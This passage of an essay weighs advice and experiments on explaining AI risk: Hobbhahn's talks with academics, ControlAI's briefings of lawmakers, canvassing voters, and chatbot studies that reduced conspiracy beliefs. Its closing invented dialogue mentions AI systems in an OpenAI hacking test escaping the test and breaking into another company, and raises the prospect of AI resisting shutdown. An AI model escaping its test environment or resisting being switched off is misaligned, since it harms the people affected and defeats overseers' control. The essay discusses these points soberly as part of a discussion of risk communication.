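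Saying so matters most when the two aims call for different policies. A parent who signs a petition for age limits on chatbots hasn't agreed that companies should slow down AI development, and an organiser who later counts that signature as support for a slowdown misrepresents it.

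## How should a first conversation go?

Someone talking to a single newcomer can ask what they already think and listen to their objection before deciding what to say, whereas a campaigner has to choose one opening for thousands of people. Most advice on these one-to-one conversations comes from people who have had many of them and judged for themselves how well they went. Researchers have also run good experiments on conversations that change people's minds, but on other subjects.

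### A poster and 100 academics

As a PhD student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them also PhD students. His count in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) includes everything from quick chats beside a poster to invited talks.

He began by trying to convince people, then switched to explaining why some people worry. One reason was morale, since hardly anyone changes their life after one conversation and most of his attempts felt like failures. The better reason is that trying to convince people led him to treat his view as correct instead of as his best guess so far, which made him less willing to engage with their questions.

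He also learned not to start with extinction. Listeners took him less seriously when he did, and some suspected a Pascal's mugging or a bid for attention. He sympathises, because he would be just as sceptical of someone who said fertiliser was going to end civilisation and couldn't explain how. It worked better to start with a technical problem that his listeners already recognised, such as that nobody can look inside a large neural network and see why it does what it does. He could then ask what might go wrong with a much more powerful system that people understood no better. Many of the conversations still reached extinction, but only after about half an hour.

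One commenter pointed out that if speakers avoid mentioning extinction, people will go on misunderstanding what AI safety is about. Some of Hobbhahn's listeners had thought it meant self-driving cars or fairness. The concern is fair, because a listener who never asks about extinction leaves with a milder claim than the one the speaker believes. Hobbhahn replied that he only advises against starting with extinction. A speaker who follows his advice should still mention it before the conversation ends.

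Hobbhahn recommends taking criticism seriously even when the answer seems obvious, since the listener may be thinking about the question for the first time. Doing so also helped him, because people noticed steps he had skipped and told him about research he didn't know. In *Marius’ alignment pitch*, his notes for others, he adds that a speaker can say "I don't know" and should mention that AI safety researchers disagree about how large the risk is.

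Even people who agreed the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work. In a later note, Hobbhahn writes that he has since talked more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and found people much more receptive. They seemed to need little explanation to be frightened by the idea of building something cleverer than us without knowing how to control it. He still guessed that fewer than one in ten changed what they did.

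All of this is one person's impression. The listeners in the later note were different people, which may partly explain the change. Hobbhahn had already suggested in 2022 that he might have become better at explaining, gained authority by becoming a PhD student, or lowered his standards. His technical opening, that nobody can interpret a neural network, suits people who train them but gives someone like a nurse no reason to be interested.

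### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, does almost the opposite. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes starting with the 2023 statement on extinction. She shows a British parliamentarian the list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and waits while they read the names. Then she asks what could be worrying these people and begins to explain how developers build AI.

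García Martínez and Hobbhahn disagree less than they seem to. Both found that a stranger can't simply assert that AI poses an extinction risk. García Martínez thinks it goes badly when she says this on her own authority, because the listener asks "How so?" and she lacks the standing to make the case alone. She therefore quotes people the listener has heard of, while Hobbhahn starts with something else.

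Her approach may suit lawmakers particularly well, because they need to know quickly whether a subject deserves 45 minutes and may later have to defend their position in public. The names also come with an explanation, so her results don't show how well the names would work alone.

García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, has a better measure of success than most. Parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she looks at what they do. One in three of those she briefed agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. She reports that by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the campaign had over 100 supporters, although staff and MPs had told her at the start that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction".

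The people who predicted that this message would fail were wrong, which is a reason not to soften a message just because a few people expect it to fail. But 100 supporters from 140 briefings doesn't mean a 70% success rate, because after the first 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, constituents wrote to their MPs, and some people got involved without ControlAI contacting them.

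A signature is also weak evidence of what the signer believes. The campaign statement reports that Nobel laureates and others have said reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and a signer can accept that without agreeing with them. The statement also says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and it calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI. A lawmaker who thinks extinction is very unlikely could sign because they want those rules. The signatures are good evidence that people will act in public after a conversation, which almost none of the studies of AI arguments measured.

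Some of García Martínez's best advice is about listening. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed unacceptable risks. People often leave an assumption like this unspoken and just say "that won't happen", so she asks questions until it comes out. Her suggested reply, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?", is weaker. Anyone would say no, but the parliamentarian only needs boards to work well enough, and could reasonably feel cornered. It would be fairer to ask what the board would have to know before it stopped the system, and whether it would find out in time.

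She also recommends being open about uncertainty and the limits of one's expertise, because lawmakers meet confident people all day. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly tells readers to be honest and curious, and to avoid insider language or tactics.

### Talking to voters

A volunteer in New York tried a third approach while canvassing for Alex Bores, a candidate in a 2026 Democratic primary. The volunteer used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and expected voters to say that AI was a bubble or a word predictor. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, the volunteer reports that about 90% of the voters had the full conversation about AI. That had never happened with any other issue in the volunteer's roughly 160 hours of canvassing for various campaigns since 2020, which included around five recent shifts for Bores.

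The 90% presumably leaves out people who walked past without stopping. The volunteer also counted four to eight "persuasive" conversations an hour. A conversation qualified if the voter took a leaflet or gave their name and postcode, and the volunteer guessed that the voter was at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores, so the count depends partly on the volunteer's own opinion.

One commenter doubted that these voters were talking about catastrophe. The commenter argued that to most people, "loss of control" means that companies, employers and governments will use AI in ways ordinary people can't influence. The volunteer replied that political allies don't need to agree on everything. That is a good answer for a canvasser, who wants a vote, but a poor one for someone explaining the risk, because the listener may agree with a sentence that the two of them understand differently. Asking what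 the listener means by "losing control" would settle it.

| | Hobbhahn | García Martínez | The New York volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listeners | Academics, mostly PhD students | UK parliamentarians and their staff | Voters in a Democratic primary |
| Opening | A technical problem | The extinction statement and its signatories | "We could lose control over it" |
| Aim | To explain why some people worry | To win public support for a campaign | To win a vote |
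| Measure of success | His own impression | Signatures | The volunteer's guess, and a leaflet or name |

Hobbhahn tried opening with both extinction and technical problems when talking to academics, but compared the two only informally. None of the three reports tried all these openings on one kind of audience, so their advice may differ partly because their listeners did. Engagious's focus groups don't settle the matter either. Someone explaining AI risk to a friend has goals closest to Hobbhahn's, but the friend's knowledge may be closer to that of the New York voters.

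### Stories, politeness and lists of answers

In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks voters about their own experiences, listens without judging and tells a story in return. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested such conversations in field experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. The changes in attitude were small but lasted for months. In one experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, while otherwise similar conversations that also included an exchange of stories changed attitudes.

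This is the best reason to think that warmth and listening matter more than argument, but it may not carry over to AI risk. That's because remembering a time when other people judged you can change how you feel about a group of strangers, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied a milder skill, conversational receptiveness, or using language that shows you are willing to engage with the other side. A receptive speaker acknowledges what the other person said, points out areas of agreement and avoids overstating their own certainty. People who followed a short recipe for this came across as better partners for future discussions, and readers rated their messages as more persuasive. Rating a message as persuasive is different from changing your mind, as the music text in the AI Impacts polls showed.

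Sacha Altay and colleagues tested answers to common objections about genetically modified food. People who read the answers became much more favourable to it than people who read a control message. Some chose the answers they wanted from a chatbot, while others read them all in a plain list. The chatbot showed no advantage, which suggests that the answers changed people's views and the back-and-forth added little.

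### What changed the minds of conspiracy believers?

The most detailed research on this question comes from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes their first study, a 2024 experiment with over 3,000 participants. People wrote down a conspiracy theory they believed, then had three rounds of conversation with an AI system. For a control group, the conversation was about something neutral. For the rest, the AI argued against the theory, and their belief in it fell by roughly 20%. According to Such Science's *Short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the effect had not faded two months later.

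*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives the original effects as 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The experiments on consensus messages found an effect on belief of about 0.12. But most participants in 2024 still believed the theory afterwards, though less firmly.

The 2026 paper reports an experiment on why the conversations worked. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. The table shows how far average belief fell from a starting point of about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

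| Version of the conversation | Study | Fall in belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dialogue | 1 | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their mind | 1 | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| The AI's answers are half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
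| Standard dialogue | 2 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant | 2 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated subject | 2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It was about as friendly as in the standard dialogue, so friendliness didn't make up for the missing evidence. Across individual conversations, belief tended to fall more when the AI's first message contained more facts and evidence, while the amount of rapport made almost no difference.

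The row about informing is the closest thing to a test of Hobbhahn's advice to "explain, don't convince". An AI that only tried to inform people changed their minds about as much as one that tried to persuade them, with much less effort to build rapport. Telling people beforehand about the aim to persuade them made no detectable difference either, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to be open about why they raised the subject.

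But the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so. Rapport or a neutral tone might add two or three points without being detected, so the differences among the values from 9 to 14 in the table mean little. The "no facts" version also removed several things at once, including sources and precise claims, so the experiment can't show which omission mattered.

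The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. This doesn't necessarily mean that conversation is mostly unnecessary, because every participant had first written down what they believed and why, and the AI used this when it wrote the message. Nobody in the study received a standard leaflet. A friend who asks "what makes you think that?" before answering gets the same information, so listening may help mainly because the speaker learns what to talk about.

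Length mattered less than one might expect. The shorter answers came to 588 words per conversation, or just under 200 in each of the AI's three messages. A person could say each message in about a minute and a half. Having the right facts ready would be harder, since an AI can produce relevant details on almost any theory, which most people can't do even on a subject they know well.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and report that belief fell by a comparable amount. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found a substantial effect on antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 believers. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, an AI moved people towards more moderate views on American support for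 Ukraine, and the change was still there a month later. The AI worked particularly well when people learned something new. Costello is also an author of the first two studies, so they are less independent than they appear.

Advocates should be careful about applying these results to AI risk. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI argued against claims contradicted by plenty of specific evidence. A speaker on AI risk argues for a disputed claim about the future, and an informed sceptic can cite facts too. The experiments show that people respond to evidence that bears on their own reasons, which is encouraging for anyone who explains either side honestly. They don't show that the same method would or should move a sceptic towards believing in catastrophic AI risk.

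In one minor result, participants who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their minds less. The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. But if it holds for AI risk, a careless first explanation could make the next one harder.

### Has anyone tested conversations about AI risk?

There seems to be no published randomised experiment on conversations about catastrophic AI risk. The Gates interviews were long one-to-one conversations, but the interviewees were specialists and there was no control group.

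The Harvard event also lacked one, and the audience mostly listened. Kestin and Soares did measure how confident people were in their own estimates. Attendees with little prior familiarity became more confident by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally be the illusion of explanatory depth. A newcomer who has just spent an hour learning that well-informed people disagree has some reason to feel less sure.

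*We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that argues for AI risk and judges it by asking users how far it changed their mind. Its makers admit that people who bother to give a rating may not be typical, and some good ratings came from AI safety researchers who presumably agreed with it beforehand. In the comments, a critic called it a "lying propaganda bot". Mikhail Samin defended it by quoting one of its answers to the critic, which, to its credit, said that most surveys of machine-learning researchers show much lower estimates than a 50% chance of doom. But "pilling" means converting people, and makers who judge a chatbot by whether it changes minds have little reason to care whether it changes them for good reasons.

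A better test would use two chatbots, one that argues that AI poses a catastrophic risk and one that argues that the risk is very small. Researchers would randomly assign unconcerned people to one of them or to a conversation about something else. If both chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, that would be a strong reason not to treat a changed mind as a sign that the argument was right.

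### "It just predicts the next word"

In this invented conversation, a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft letters is having lunch with a friend who worries about AI. The nurse mentions a headline about AI wiping people out. "It just predicts the next word," she says. "I use it every day. How could that kill anyone?"

"I do worry about that," says the friend, "but first tell me what you mean. Do you think AI can't do much, or that it might be able to do a lot but would have no reason to harm us?"

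She thinks about it. "The second one, I suppose. It writes my letter and then it stops. It isn't after anything."

"So even a much cleverer one would do what you asked and then just sit there, because there's nothing it's trying to get?"

"Yes. Exactly."

"I think you're right about the letters," says the friend. "And it does work by predicting what comes next. Companies train it to copy how people write, but they also give it jobs, score the results, and adjust it until it scores better. So it ends up picking words that get the job done, and some of those words are commands that a computer carries out. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its systems could hack, the systems got out of the test and broke into another company."

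"But hacking was the job."

"It was. The investigators think they were mostly trying to find out how the test worked, so I can't tell you they were after anything bigger."

"Well, there you are."

"So you think AIs will only ever try to do the job they're given. I think that once those jobs last for months, staying switched on becomes part of doing them, and I'm not sure we'd notice in time. What would make you worry?"

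"If one of them stopped people from switching it off, and nobody had asked it to hack anything."

"That's fair. I'd worry less if they'd been doing year-long jobs for a while and still let people stop them."

The nurse still thinks the headline was silly, but she and her friend have found that they disagree about step 3 of the argument, specifically whether goals that serve one task will turn into reasons to keep control. Her remark that "it just predicts the next word" could have meant several other things. If she had meant that AI can't do much, her friend would have needed to talk about what current systems can do, because the point about training would not have answered her objection.

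The friend's moves rest on evidence of very different quality.

| What the friend does | What supports it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks what the nurse means before answering | García Martínez's experience, and the tailored arguments in the conspiracy experiments | No experiment compared tailored with untailored arguments |
| Repeats her objection until she says "exactly" | Research on conversational receptiveness | It measured how people saw the speaker and the message more than what they came to believe |
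| Explains how training works and gives one real incident | The conspiracy experiments, where facts and reasoning carried the effect | Those facts argued against claims that were mostly false |
| Admits that hacking was the job | Research on written two-sided messages | Few studies tested concessions separately |
| Starts with how the system works, although she asked about death | Hobbhahn's experience | García Martínez had success with extinction as the opening |
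| Doesn't press her to agree | Hobbhahn's experience, and the AI that only informed people | The AI's instructions were hidden from participants, so they may not have noticed a difference |

Asking what would change each other's mind has the least support as a way to persuade. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did this for weeks and hardly changed their views. It is still worth doing, because the friend and the nurse each leave with something to look out for, and both have taken the same risk of turning out to be wrong.

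She might also ask, "What am I supposed to do about it?" A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez with nearly the same question, and she now mentions possible next steps much earlier. With a friend, it seems better to wait for the question. Hobbhahn found that people who accepted the basic case tended to ask how they could help, and asking for their help before then can make the whole explanation sound like recruitment.
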